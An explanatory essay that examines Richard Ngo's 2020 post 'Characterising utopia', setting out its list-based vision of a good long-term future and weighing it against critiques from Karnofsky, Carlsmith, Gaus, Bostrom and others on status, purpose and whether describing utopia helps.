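# Richard Ngo's "Characterising utopia": what a very good long-term future might contain

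## The essay, its background and its method

"Characterising utopia" is an essay by Richard Ngo about how good the far future could be. It lists changes that would improve individual lives, people's relationships and humanity as a whole, and ends with changes Ngo was unsure whether to welcome. He uses "utopia" to mean a future far better than the present, and does not draw up plans for a perfect state.

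Ngo published *Characterising utopia* in January 2020 on his blog, Thinking Complete. He also posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and future technology, and on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him, Ngo is an AI researcher and philosopher who worked on safety at DeepMind and began a doctorate in the philosophy of machine learning at Cambridge, which he left in 2021 to study AI governance at OpenAI. He has since left OpenAI to work independently, and in December 2025 he published a collection of 22 science fiction stories, as Hsu notes in *Dreamers and Doomers*, an episode of the Manifold podcast.

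Many readers of both sites take some interest in longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that if civilisation survives, far more people will live in the future than live now, and their welfare does not matter less just because it comes later. Much longtermist writing is about preventing catastrophe, which leaves open what a surviving civilisation would have to look forward to. The EA Forum's *Flourishing futures* page collects writing on that subject. Its main questions are what kinds of very good future are possible, how good and how likely each one is, and what would change the odds. Ngo's essay is almost entirely about the first question.

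### The gap Ngo set out to fill

Ngo thinks earlier writers on good futures looked at too few kinds of change, and he criticises three groups of them.

Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to exceed the present limits of the human body and mind. Their standard statement is the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) compiled with help from nearly a hundred contributors. In it, transhumanists look forward to technologies that end ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Ngo complains that transhumanists describe improved individuals and neglect the relationships between them. He attributes this to the individualism of modern societies, and especially of transhumanists, but observes that most people, when asked what makes their lives meaningful, put their relationships first.

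In *Walden Two* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner imagined a community that experiments to find out which behaviour is best for the group and how a person can come to behave that way. In one passage that Ngo quotes, the planners gradually build up people's tolerance for frustration, much as a doctor immunises a patient with measured doses. In Aldous Huxley's *Island* (1962), people belong to Mutual Adoption Clubs, where fifteen to twenty-five couples of all ages adopt one another and one another's children. The islanders also give strong, domineering men hard and dangerous work, so that these men satisfy their craving for power on things instead of on their families.

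Ngo grants that these books take social life seriously, but objects that such writers usually ignore how far technology could change the human condition. The word "usually" is necessary because Skinner thought of behavioural engineering as a technology, and Huxley's islanders use a psychedelic drug as part of their education. But neither novelist considers changes as large as those Ngo has in mind, such as living for many centuries or uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer.

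His third group is the utilitarians, who hold that the best outcome is the one with the most welfare. In the simplest version, each person's life gets a number for how well it goes, and the value of a future with *n* people is the sum w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ. Ngo only reports the common criticism that any such measure oversimplifies what people care about, and refers readers to an encyclopedia entry for the debate. The criticism has some force, because the sum doesn't record friendships themselves. A world of close friends and a world of contented recluses come out equal whenever their totals match. A utilitarian who thinks welfare has several ingredients could reply that a good measure of it already counts friendship, so the recluses would score lower. Someone who measures welfare by pleasure alone can't give this reply, at least if the recluses enjoy themselves just as much.

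### Checking the charge of individualism

The complaint against transhumanists is the one that shapes the essay, since it explains why Ngo gives relationships their own part. In a footnote, he cites three examples that support the complaint to quite different degrees: Bostrom's FAQ, Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on fun, and the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels.

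Bostrom discusses both relationships and communities in the FAQ, so Ngo's claim that they are conspicuously absent is wrong as a description of the text. The claim does fit the passage Ngo quotes, which lists what many transhumanists yearn for (towering intellect, unlimited youth, control over their own moods) and mentions love only once, between pleasure and artistic appreciation, as a capacity that a person might have more of. But elsewhere Bostrom counts it as progress when people become better able to shape how they relate to others. He hopes for technologies that would strengthen commitment to a loved one, gives time with loved ones as a reason for wanting a longer life, and suggests that future minds might share memories directly. He also wants to leave room for groups that withdraw from the wider world to try new forms of communal living.

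Ngo would have had a stronger case if he had challenged Bostrom's standard of improvement. By that standard, the human condition has improved if the conditions of individual humans have improved, and competent adults are usually the best judges of their own good. Relationships then matter as things that individuals may choose to want. Part of the FAQ's answer to what kind of society posthumans would live in is "You decide". Bostrom is also wary of group feeling and lists tribalism among the human traits that have left deep scars on history, while Ngo wants to keep the good parts of it.

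Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, calls his subject fun theory. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page defines this as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. It uses "fun" broadly, and lists love and social interaction among the many things a fulfilled life requires. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the theory into advice for anyone imagining a world where people might want to live. Five or six of the laws are about other people. In one, he warns against giving everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner. In another, he observes that our ancestors lived in bands of about fifty, where many more people could be the best at something than can when each person competes with billions. He adds that the inhabitants of a good future may care about friends and family, common projects and high ideals.

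That is more than Ngo's footnote suggests, though most of the other laws concern how one person's life feels from the inside, including its challenge, novelty and surprises. Yudkowsky's case for relationships partly fits this pattern. He argues that other minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and that we deal with them through sympathy, so a life with less need of other people is simpler and poorer. He does not address whether a friendship or a community might be going well or badly in itself. Ngo also borrowed from the work he criticises, as one of his headings, "Justified expectation of pleasant surprises", is the title of a Yudkowsky post.

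The Culture fits least well. Ngo calls it very individualistic, and it is individualistic about what people may do. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks explains that nothing there is compulsory and that it has no laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invitations to parties, and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, likewise identifies the Culture's philosophy with liberalism on the largest possible scale. But most of its people choose to live together, which is much closer to what Ngo asks for than his label suggests. The most common way of life Banks describes is a loosely related group of several generations sharing a semi-communal house or cluster of houses. A child there probably has no brother or sister but has a great many aunts and uncles. A person's full name usually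 includes the house they grew up in, and any citizen may call for a vote on any issue.

Ngo's charge is accurate only in a narrower form than he wrote. Bostrom and Yudkowsky do mention relationships, but they mostly treat them as one ingredient of an individual's good life and say little about how to improve them. Ngo's own list only partly corrects this. Of its twenty main entries, nine fall under individual lives, five under relationships and six under humanity overall.

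### A list instead of a story

The essay consists mostly of nested bullet points. Each main entry names a broad good, such as health or wealth, and the entries indented below it give specific forms of that good or ways to reach it. Three headings cover individual lives, relationships with others and humanity overall. A fourth, "Contentious changes", has eight main entries, including privacy and value drift (change over time in what people or societies value).

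Ngo puts a change in the first three parts if there are straightforward reasons to think it better than the present, or better than a move in the opposite direction. He classes a change as contentious if the future might move a long way along some dimension and he cannot tell which direction would be an improvement. He counts less loneliness as a clear improvement, but privacy as contentious because he can picture a good society with almost no secrets and another in which people control everything that others may know about them.

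The rule considers changes one at a time, which is a weakness because two changes can each be an improvement and still interfere with each other. Ngo recognises this in at least one case. He leans towards letting people live in radically different ways, but admits that widespread disagreement about goals would make the rest of his list harder to achieve. *31 Laws of Fun* has the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky ends by leaving the simultaneous solution of all his requirements as an exercise for the reader.

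Ngo hesitated for some time before publishing the essay because it seemed a little naive to him. He worried partly that its claims do not form one coherent narrative, but decided that this was a merit. He thinks grand narratives are more seductive than lists but also more likely to miss the point entirely. A sound reason for this, which he does not spell out, is that the parts of a story about a future society have to fit together, so one bad assumption can spoil the whole. A reader who rejects Ngo's views on romance, by contrast, can discard them and keep what he writes about war. The drawback of a list is that it does not show what an ordinary day would be like, which is where Yudkowsky tells would-be authors to begin.

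He has a second reason, which is about readers. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had found that merely describing a utopia makes it sound centralised and imposed from above, and that people dislike this. Separate features, Ngo reasons, should do so less than a picture of a whole society. (Karnofsky, in *Visualizing Utopia*, later returned to the problem and added that utopias also tend to sound dull and alien.)

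Ngo writes much of the list in the future tense, which can mislead. He explains in a footnote that he did this for style and that readers should take the descriptions as "expressions of possibility and hope", not as confident predictions. This answers the objection that nobody can know such things, but not for every line. For example, he extrapolates from past economic development to argue that almost everyone will be very rich by today's standards within centuries, and a reader may fairly judge that as a forecast.

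### Why he wrote it, and what worried him

Ngo's stated reason for describing utopia is that a clearer vision of it will probably motivate people to work on the problems that stand in the way. He does not argue for this at length. Yudkowsky had already made a similar case in *The Uses of Fun Theory* (2009). He quotes the novelist Susan Ertz's joke that millions long for immortality who cannot fill a rainy Sunday afternoon, and answers that it will sound plausible for as long as people cannot imagine what to do with the afternoon. On this view, vagueness about the future does harm because it makes a better world seem not worth the trouble. Yudkowsky also thought the exercise could backfire, and ended his laws by warning that picturing much better worlds in detail can drain a person emotionally.

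Material life has improved greatly over history, but Ngo does not think social life necessarily has, and he suspects that material progress often makes social life worse. As people need less time to get necessities, they can live more on their own terms, but they also have more time to compete for status, where one person can rise only if another falls. Because competing takes effort, people can end up collectively worse off than if nobody had tried. Ngo says he does not know how to solve this.

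If Ngo is right, health and wealth might come from trends already under way, but better friendships and communities, which he accuses others of neglecting, would have to come about despite one of those trends. He believes humanity has the potential to manage this, but his list doesn't explain how.

### Reception

The essay drew a modest response. In 2026 it had 50 points (a tally of readers' votes) and three comments on the EA Forum, and 40 points and five comments on LessWrong. It came second on the EA Forum's "Flourishing futures" page, below a 2021 essay on utopia by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which had 86 points.

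One commenter on the EA Forum raised an objection from *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, a book of political philosophy, without fully accepting it. According to the objection, very similar societies can differ enormously in how good they are, so anyone aiming at a distant utopia will probably miss, and people should make local improvements instead. Another reader replied that if the best societies are very different from the present one, that is a reason to search more widely. The objection applies somewhat less to Ngo's essay because he names directions of improvement rather than a single target. But if small differences between societies matter that much, a change that looks good in isolation may turn out badly when combined with others, and his rule for sorting changes does not test for that.

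Ngo corrected one attribution in the essay after a comment on LessWrong. He had warned that people able to edit their own minds might come under pressure to remove what makes them human, and had credited the idea to *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploaded minds. Hanson replied that some people do expect this, but he does not. He could not rule it out in the long run, but thought it not at all likely in the short run. Ngo apologised and cited a post by the blogger Scott Alexander instead.

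Another reader there called the post deeply underrated and asked whether Ngo or anyone else had written a story set in a future that would do well on its measures. The reader had been looking for depictions of a good future and had mostly been disappointed.

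## The improvements the essay proposes

### Individual lives

Ngo begins with health, which he calls perhaps the clearest way to improve the human condition. He wants to cure diseases and prevent accidents, and singles out mental illness as especially neglected. He counts ageing as a disease, and on some moral views the most important one, because it stops people from living fulfilling lives many times longer than they now expect. He accepts that a society without death would face hard ethical and practical questions, but doesn't think they justify making people die against their will.

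Ngo expects automation to reduce, and finally remove, the need to work for a living. He suggests that virtual life may be the most complete way to secure both health and wealth. People in a virtual world could have possessions on demand and no physical discomforts, so they might spend nearly all their time there and eventually upload their minds. Nothing later in his list depends on this, so a reader who thinks an upload would only be a copy of the person can still accept the other improvements.

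Ngo argues for ending suffering. He thinks evolution left people with extremes of pain that are stronger and easier to reach than the extremes of pleasure, and that bioengineering and neuroscience might change this balance. He follows the philosopher David Pearce, whose abolitionist project aims to eradicate suffering through biotechnology. But Ngo thinks something like physical pain or frustration might be worth keeping for variety, as long as it came nowhere near the worst extremes. He wants to end suffering for animals and any conscious aliens or AIs too, and believes that animals endure the most horrific suffering today.

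Ngo is more adventurous about happiness. He argues that people's ability to enjoy music was an accident of evolution, yet it enriches their lives, so experiences designed on purpose could be richer still. This makes it plausible that unfamiliar pleasures remain to be discovered. It gives less support to his other suggestion, that the ecstasy of the best day of someone's life could become their normal state, because people judge a day partly by comparing it with other days. Ngo would presumably reply that engineers could change that tendency too.

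Ngo doesn't think happiness is enough, because people also have plans. He thinks the best goals are ones people have to struggle for but can achieve. He leaves room for those who would rather pursue peace and self-knowledge, and for those who would make their lives dramatic or beautiful even if that made them less happy. He also wants people to cultivate virtue, which changes how they respond to events rather than the events themselves. He doesn't rank the virtues, because Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha emphasised different ones, and he leaves the choice to individuals and societies.

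Ngo expects further increases in intelligence to open up vast areas of thought, as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human one did. He also proposes improving self-control. In his view, people procrastinate and fall into addictions because different modules of the mind pull against one another. Brain modification, or a good AI assistant, might help someone stick to the choices they endorse on reflection. Much would then depend on who decides which choices those are, particularly if the assistant is doing the nudging.

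A life of many centuries could still become tedious. Ngo had discussed this problem in *Implementations of immortality* (2018), a blog post about what would keep people happy however long they lived. A friend had proposed continual novelty. Ngo answered that almost every game of Go is new, yet a player would tire of Go, then of chess, and eventually of all board games. He thought people instead need to feel that they are making progress. They should keep their past with them and be able to expect a qualitatively better future, while they continue to grow and others increasingly recognise their achievements.

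In *Characterising utopia*, Ngo suggests that lives could consist of distinct phases, and that people would move on once they had gained all they wanted from one. A later phase might make no sense to someone in an earlier one, as adulthood makes little sense to a child. If so, they couldn't make a fully informed choice to enter it. Ngo separately proposes "guardrails" that would make long lives very hard to ruin irreversibly, but these would help here only if people could return to an earlier phase.

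### Relationships

Ngo finds it plausible that Westerners are poorer in relationships than they have ever been. He offers no evidence for this, but his proposals depend only on the weaker claim that most relationships fall well short of what they could be. He attributes this to fear of vulnerability, lack of time and ignorance, since hardly anyone teaches people how to be a good friend. Many of his remedies are therefore ordinary, such as better teaching and better social norms. To end loneliness, he would help each person find people they can flourish with, and support anyone who struggles to make or keep friends.

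Trust may be harder to arrange. Ngo thinks friendship and romance both depend on deep commitment and on each person knowing that the other will be there. He notes that a lack of shared adversity might prevent such bonds, and one of his examples of a close-knit group is soldiers who trust each other with their lives. Most of the improvements he lists remove adversity, so people in his utopia might have to seek some out, perhaps on dangerous expeditions.

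Longer lives would let friendships deepen over centuries, and friends could part for long periods without fearing that they would never meet again. The friend in the 2018 post worried that someone who had been close to enough people would stop seeing any of them as unique. Ngo believed that people differ enough to prevent this, but conceded that many would settle on a type. He suggested that social expectations could push them to vary, with a few deep friendships at one age and a wide circle at another.

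Ngo would also widen families. Many children now get to know only a handful of adults, and he wants them to befriend and learn from more, though he is unsure about fully communal parenting. He also imagines direct links between brains, which could convey far more than speech and gesture. Linked people might feel as if someone else were finishing their thoughts, and the boundary between them might fade. He leaves open how far that should go.

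Ngo includes politics here because he wants people to feel that they belong to something larger than themselves. Modern societies are too big for most people to influence, so he would give individuals much more say over local questions and an equal vote on the largest ones. The local say matters more, because in a civilisation of trillions an equal vote is a mark of respect but gives nobody noticeable influence.

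### Humanity as a whole

Ngo has in mind a future with trillions of people. He warns that people judge very large numbers badly, but still thinks that the more people there are with worthwhile lives, the better. He hopes for progress in how people act as well as in moral theory, and expects it to include basic rights and a real chance of a good life for everyone. He also looks forward to a growing variety of cultures, and perhaps to new intelligent species, which humanity might create or branch into.

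Much of this requires people to work together far better than they do now, through political institutions that are transparent, accountable and responsive. One result would be the end of war. Ngo observes that some war will be humanity's last, and hopes that this will be for the right reason rather than because nobody survived it.

Coordination would also have to prevent a return to subsistence. Wealth could grow enormously and still leave most people with barely enough to live on, if population grew faster. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), gives reasons to expect something like this. Evolution requires only that heritable traits cause some lineages to reproduce faster than others. Once a single lineage started multiplying without limit, everyone else would have to compete with it for resources, even if they had no interest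 in reproducing. The low birth rates of today's wealthy societies could be temporary.

Settling space would not remove the problem. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a constant speed close to that of light, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so it grows eightfold between the civilisation's 10,000th and 20,000th years. Over the same period, a population growing by 1% a year would multiply by about 10⁴³. Ngo's future can therefore combine a population of trillions with widespread wealth only if something holds reproduction down everywhere and permanently. New species would make that harder, since each is another lineage that might start multiplying. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that the competition would be hostile, because evolution often rewards cooperation, but cooperative lineages can also run out of room.

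### Status competition

Even if everyone stayed rich, people would still compare themselves with one another. Ngo thinks they seek attractive partners, prestigious jobs and wealth largely to look better than others, and most must fail because not everyone can reach the top.

Economic history offers some evidence that wealth doesn't cure this. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom, interviewed in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), estimates that people work perhaps 25% less. They spent most of the gains on consumption, and much of that on positional goods, which people value for being better than what others have. Economic growth can't satisfy everyone who wants such goods, for example when two billionaires both want the biggest yacht in the world.

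Ngo has two remedies. He would encourage many separate scales of success, so that people measure themselves within the communities they care about most and not against the whole world. He would also rotate recognition, so that nobody is always at the bottom and everyone can look forward to a turn. (For people who simply enjoy dominating others, he suggests recreational sport.)

The economist David Friedman describes something like the separate scales in *Subjective Status or Fooling Our Genes*. When he was a student at Harvard, some people put on plays and others ran the political clubs, and each group knew that its own members were the important people. He calls this the ideal social system, with "everyone at the top of his own ladder". Jeff Kaufman makes a similar case in *Parallel Status Hierarchies* (2018), pointing out that birdwatchers can rank even the lowliest birdwatcher above everyone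 who doesn't watch birds.

A calculation shows how much this could achieve (the example is the writer's own, not Ngo's). With one ranking, 10% of people are in the top tenth. With ten independent rankings, the chance of missing the top tenth in every one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The share of people in the top tenth of at least one is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Alexey Guzey's *Hierarchies of Status* contains a similar calculation for video games. If people's skills at two games are independent, 75% of people are above average in at least one of them.

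By the same arithmetic, though, 65% of people are in the bottom tenth of at least one ranking. Extra rankings help only if people dwell on the ones where they do well. Friedman believes they do, and says he spends little time thinking about the groups where he is unimportant.

Real rankings also overlap, since money, confidence and good health help in many contests. If every pair of the ten rankings had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed bell curves, only about 40% of people would reach the top tenth of at least one. If all ten put people in the same order, the figure would be 10%. It would also be 10% if the rankings were independent but everyone cared about only one of them, such as wealth. Guzey thinks people will very likely combine the hierarchies into something like one overall ranking wherever they can see how everyone stands in each. Kaufman accepts that even a devoted birdwatcher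 looks up to senators and film stars, and that status gained through birdwatching counts mainly among other birdwatchers.

Ngo refers readers to *Fragmented status doesn't help*, in which Katja Grace objects to Friedman's argument. She grants that smaller groups may leave more people pleased with themselves, but argues that within each group, one member's gain in status is still another's loss.

Grace argues that whether dividing people into groups increases total status depends on how they measure it. In a single ranking of 100 people, each person has on average 49.5 people above them and 49.5 below. In ten groups of ten, each has on average 4.5 above and 4.5 below. This helps people who mind having others above them and hurts those who enjoy having others below them, while the average percentile stays the same. Grace suspects that people care about some mixture of these measures, since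 the maker of the best rhubarb pie at a state fair doesn't feel nearly as important as a president. Moving people to groups where they can excel doesn't clearly help either, because a talented newcomer pushes down the members already competing there.

Grace is right that more groups would not end the rivalry, but Ngo's proposal only needs fewer people to feel like failures, and Grace's argument leaves that possible. As a medical student observed in *How to Game Status Hierarchies* (2012), belonging to several groups also spreads the risk, because someone who falls out with their poker friends can spend more time with the birdwatchers. But Ngo also worries about the effort people waste on competing, and they could waste as much of it across many groups as in one.

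Ranking people by age would avoid that waste, because nobody can grow older faster by trying. Ngo outlined this system in *Implementations of immortality*. People would respect their elders simply for being old, some prestigious groups would admit only those above a certain age, and strong norms would set out which activities suit each stage of life. Ngo argued that this is the only kind of hierarchy in which everyone can keep rising. The young would get the least respect, but they would experience the most novelty and would know that they would gain respect as they aged.

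Seniority would come slowly. Suppose that nobody dies, and that a person is born into a population of 10 billion that grows by 100 million births a year. That person would take 100 years to become older than half the population and 900 years to reach the oldest tenth, by which time there would be 100 billion people. Ngo saw that the system depends on continuing births, but did not discuss how to keep them at a level that resources can support. Growth by a fixed number each year is far slower than growth by a fixed percentage, so an expanding civilisation could keep up with it, though somebody would still have to hold births at that number.

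Ngo also admitted that age hierarchies tend to hold back social and technological progress, and that a society with strong norms has to deal with people who defy them. He suggested separate communities that rebels could join, but still thought this a very difficult problem. He acknowledged, too, that people of the same age could go on competing with each other. In the 2020 essay, he asks only that everyone have a time of recognition, and offers the age system as one example of how to arrange it.

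### Purpose when nobody needs help

If a future society removes most suffering, its members lose one of the best reasons for doing anything, which is to help people in need. Ngo concedes that dramatically improving someone else's life would be much harder than it is today, but says people could still make a difference to others through their relationships, set themselves goals in order to grow, and express themselves in art or in how they live.

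That may be enough for a society that has only become healthy and rich. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a harder case, a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical use. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as a relatively superficial problem, which a good leisure culture could solve. The problem is worse if machines also make people's efforts at self-improvement pointless. Tiny robots might exercise a person's body during sleep, and AI might edit new knowledge directly into the brain. Growth, one of Ngo's answers, then seems like a slow way to get what machines could provide overnight. Relationships are also at risk if, as Bostrom told Clearer Thinking, AI becomes better company than people.

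Bostrom starts his reply with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily, and adds the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness. He then proposes artificial purpose: people in utopia could adopt goals that forbid them to use technological shortcuts. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but the goal includes a rule against doing so, and that rule makes the game possible.

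Some people will find such goals fake, so Bostrom looks for purposes that people don't have to invent. If someone cares about a friend, and the friend wants them to do something personally, no machine can do it for them. He admits that this example is "a bit hokey" on its own, but thinks traditions often work the same way, because a robot that performed a ritual would not be continuing the tradition. He expects most of the remaining natural purposes to come from other people and shared culture. This supports Ngo's reliance on relationships, and also his appeal to self-expression, since the significance of a work of art often depends on who made it and why. Growth gets the least support, unless people value the effort itself, as golfers do.

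Scott Alexander was less convinced. In his *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, he calls some of the solutions a little gimmicky, such as one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. He also doubts that sport would survive, because weightlifting would lose most of its excitement if scientists could calculate exactly how much each person would be able to lift after a given course of training. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, of zones without protective technology, where a climber who fell would die. However, such zones would lack the guardrails that Ngo wants for long lives.

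Hammerton finds Bostrom's exploration of these questions highly effective but incomplete. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people couldn't do if all their efforts were redundant. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and builds a theory of meaning that allows for this. Hammerton thinks the theory is plausible, but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh immense pleasure against a loss of meaning, so nobody can tell whether the exchange would be worth making.

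Schwitzgebel doubts that the problem would arise in this form. He thinks people would still have plenty to strive for, because only one person can come first in a contest and multiplying lineages would compete for every piece of ground. This offers Ngo little comfort, because people would be competing for status and scarce resources, which is the kind of competition he most wants them to escape.

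## Does describing a good future help?

Ngo hoped that a clearer vision of utopia would motivate people to work towards it. He may be wrong about how people respond to such visions, and it is unclear whether anyone alive now can see far enough ahead to describe a good future usefully. Other longtermist writers have discussed both problems since 2020 and disagree about how specific a description should be.

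### What people think of utopias

Holden Karnofsky, whose earlier remark about utopias sounding centralised had encouraged Ngo to write a list, returned to the subject on his blog, Cold Takes, in late 2021. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he argues that utopias tend to sound dull because they lack conflict, which people enjoy overcoming and which often brings them together. They also tend to sound homogeneous, because any specific picture of daily life appeals to only a small fraction of readers, and alien, because people would miss many things they value about their present lives but couldn't easily name. A writer can avoid these problems by promising only that people will be free to choose, as the philosopher Robert Nozick did when he imagined people moving between voluntary communities. But then readers have little to picture, and the vision doesn't excite them.

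Karnofsky also surveyed several hundred people online. No full utopia averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale. In the highest-rated one, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else's life. Its description also included everyone being rich, happy and fulfilled, but a version without these details still came third. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, even though most respondents were on the political left. Single properties scored much higher. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and an end to discrimination by race or gender each averaged 4.5 or higher.

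This is reasonable evidence for Ngo's decision to list properties, at least if he wants readers to like them. But each high-scoring property removes something almost everyone already hates. Some of Ngo's entries, such as curing diseases and ending war, do the same. Others would have people upload their minds, link their brains or split into several species, and the survey gives no reason to think the public would welcome those. Karnofsky's explanation of why utopias sound alien suggests the public wouldn't.

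People can also like every feature of an imagined society but dislike the society as a whole. Karnofsky read a summary of *Walden Two*, in which people work four hours a day, choose where to work and spend their leisure on art and sport. He thought each sentence described an improvement for most people, but when he pictured the place, he imagined fake smiles and an ominous pressure not to complain. Listing features separately only delays this reaction, because anyone who wonders what it would be like to live in Ngo's future has to imagine them together.

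People may also not mean what they say about peace and plenty. In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky quotes a post from Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, that calls people's allegiance to such ideals "paper thin". According to the post, they praise harmony because it sounds good, but crave conflict that they expect to win. If so, people give "no violent conflict" high scores partly because it sounds good. Most of Karnofsky's other links are to fiction and television, including *The Great British Baking Show*, where people have plenty of drama without violence or poverty. He doesn't mention Ngo's essay, which had been online for almost two years by then.

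Karnofsky's own solution was to describe a range of utopias and let readers find the point that suited them. At the conservative end, the world is exactly as it is now except that nobody gets cancer. A reader can then remove other plainly bad things, such as hunger. Further along, people no longer need to work to live and make far more ambitious art. One piece might let someone live through fifty years of another person's life, including a marriage that slowly fails, so that a song they hear in a bar at the end has its full effect. People in this world still get jealous, fail in their careers and make fun of one another's taste. In the next version they are calmer and kinder, which Karnofsky admits makes this world sound a little duller. At the radical end, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time.

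Ngo puts modest and extreme changes side by side. His entries would be easier to use if he had ordered them from modest to extreme, because readers could see where they began to feel uncomfortable and ask why.

Karnofsky finds none of these worlds satisfying alone, and prefers a waiting room with a door to each. People could choose a door, return later to try another, or design a new world and add it to the list. This deals with homogeneity well, but each person chooses a door individually. If a woman wants permanent bliss and her husband wants ambition and rivalry, either one of them gives way or they part. Ngo would presumably mind this a good deal, since he starts by observing that most people put their relationships first.

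### Too small or too vague

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has the opposite worry, that most utopias are not strange enough. In *Actually possible*, Carlsmith (2021) separates concrete utopias, which writers describe in specific and usually human-scale terms, from sublime ones, in which they emphasise how far the future would exceed anything people now understand. He doesn't much mind if concrete utopias sound unappealing, because people's failure to imagine a perfect society is little evidence of how good a society could be. He objects that they are too small, since people tend to imagine their present lives with the problems removed and more of the best parts. He borrows Nick Bostrom's comparison to great apes debating whether to evolve into humans, who correctly list unlimited bananas among the advantages but miss nearly everything else.

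Sublime utopias can lose all content. Carlsmith compares two ideas of heaven. Some people will object to a heaven where angels sing and families are reunited, because they don't like hymns. Nobody can object to the details of a heaven that is eternal union with God in a love beyond human understanding, but few people will find it very exciting.

Carlsmith's solution is to start from the best moments of people's lives and imagine going much further in the same direction. His model is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008), written as if by someone in a posthuman future, who asks present-day readers to remember their best moments and treat them as evidence of what life could be. Carlsmith concludes that life can be at least as good as the best experience anyone has had. This is hard to dispute if it means only that such moments are possible, but whether a person could live like that for a century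 is less clear. He also concludes that those experiences are nowhere near the limit. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and small changes in its chemistry already alter experience dramatically, so he argues that much larger changes ought to be possible. He recognises that this argument could fail if vast new states of mind are possible but human values are too limited to give people a reason to want them.

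Carlsmith's objection applies to much of Ngo's list. More widespread luxuries, fewer hang-ups about sex and more say in local politics are all improvements on familiar things. So are most of the entries on relationships, except for the links between brains. The objection doesn't apply to the new emotions that Ngo hopes people will design, to states of consciousness that he calls inconceivable today, or to phases of life that people in earlier phases couldn't understand. Ngo also suggests that the ecstasy of someone's greatest day could become their normal state. Like Bostrom's letter, this starts from the best experiences people already have.

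A small entry can still be right, since someone who has no friends has good reason to want some, whatever a planet-sized brain might enjoy. But it would be a mistake to think that such entries make up most of what is at stake. Ngo's format makes that mistake a little easier, because recreational sport and the settlement of other galaxies both appear as bullet points.

Carlsmith doesn't think people should spend much time now working out the details of utopia. He would leave that to a wiser and safer civilisation. He wants people today to protect the chance that such a civilisation will exist, while keeping a rough idea of how much could be lost.

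### Climbing the nearest hill

A commenter had put to Ngo the case for local improvement, which comes from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who wrote *The Tyranny of the Ideal*. Replying to critics of the book, Gaus (2018) explains the reasoning with a simple model. A society can leave each of ten areas of life to markets, officials or democratic votes, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible societies. Gaus thinks the areas interact, so the effect on justice of changing one depends on how the others work. If each area affected justice separately, reformers could eventually reach the best society by improving the areas one by one.

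His example uses four areas, invented scores for justice, and a reformer whose ideal is to decide everything democratically except the supply of private goods.

| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| Vote on public goods | Votes | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| Officials set incomes | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
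| Ideal | Votes | Market | Votes | Votes | 100 |

Voting on public goods brings the society closer to the ideal but makes it less just, because the rich can use their wealth to sway the votes. Letting officials set incomes makes it more just, but the reformer thinks it leads away from self-government. So the reformer has to choose between improving things now and approaching the ideal. Gaus argues that this choice becomes almost certain to arise as institutions and the connections between them multiply.

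The reformer might accept the loss if the ideal were really worth 100. Gaus doubts that anyone could know this, because people understand societies like their own and can say very little about how a distant combination of institutions would work. If the reformer is mistaken, people will have made sacrifices for nothing. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, stresses in its account of the book that accepting such a loss can easily make life harsher and less fair for some people while they wait for a promised improvement.

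Gaus partly accepts the other commenter's reply that people should search more widely. He compares reform to product research, in which a manufacturer has most teams make small changes to a product but assigns a few to radical designs. A company that only refined its videotape recorders would never have developed laser discs. He also thinks people with different ideas of justice can point out improvements that others have missed. But the manufacturer has only "hunches, hopes and dreams" about the radical designs, with no useful probabilities. The reply therefore justifies research but doesn't settle how far a society should act on the results. Ngo's essay is research of this kind, and he harms nobody by imagining a world without secrets.

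Gaus's model is a bigger problem for Ngo's habit of judging changes one at a time, because the more changes a society makes, the more ways they can interfere with each other. But some of the changes Ngo describes, such as treating depression, don't require Gaus's choice between improving the present and moving toward an ideal, because they do both.

### A narrow target

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the quality of the long-term future deserves much more attention than it gets, but he is against choosing a particular ideal. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) estimates the expected value of the future by multiplying humanity's chance of surviving this century by how good the future would be if it did, as a fraction of the best feasible future. His illustrative figures are 80% and 10%, which give 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making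 survival certain would add 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 0.72, or 36 times as much. He accepts that improving the future may be much harder than improving the chance of survival, so he concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority.

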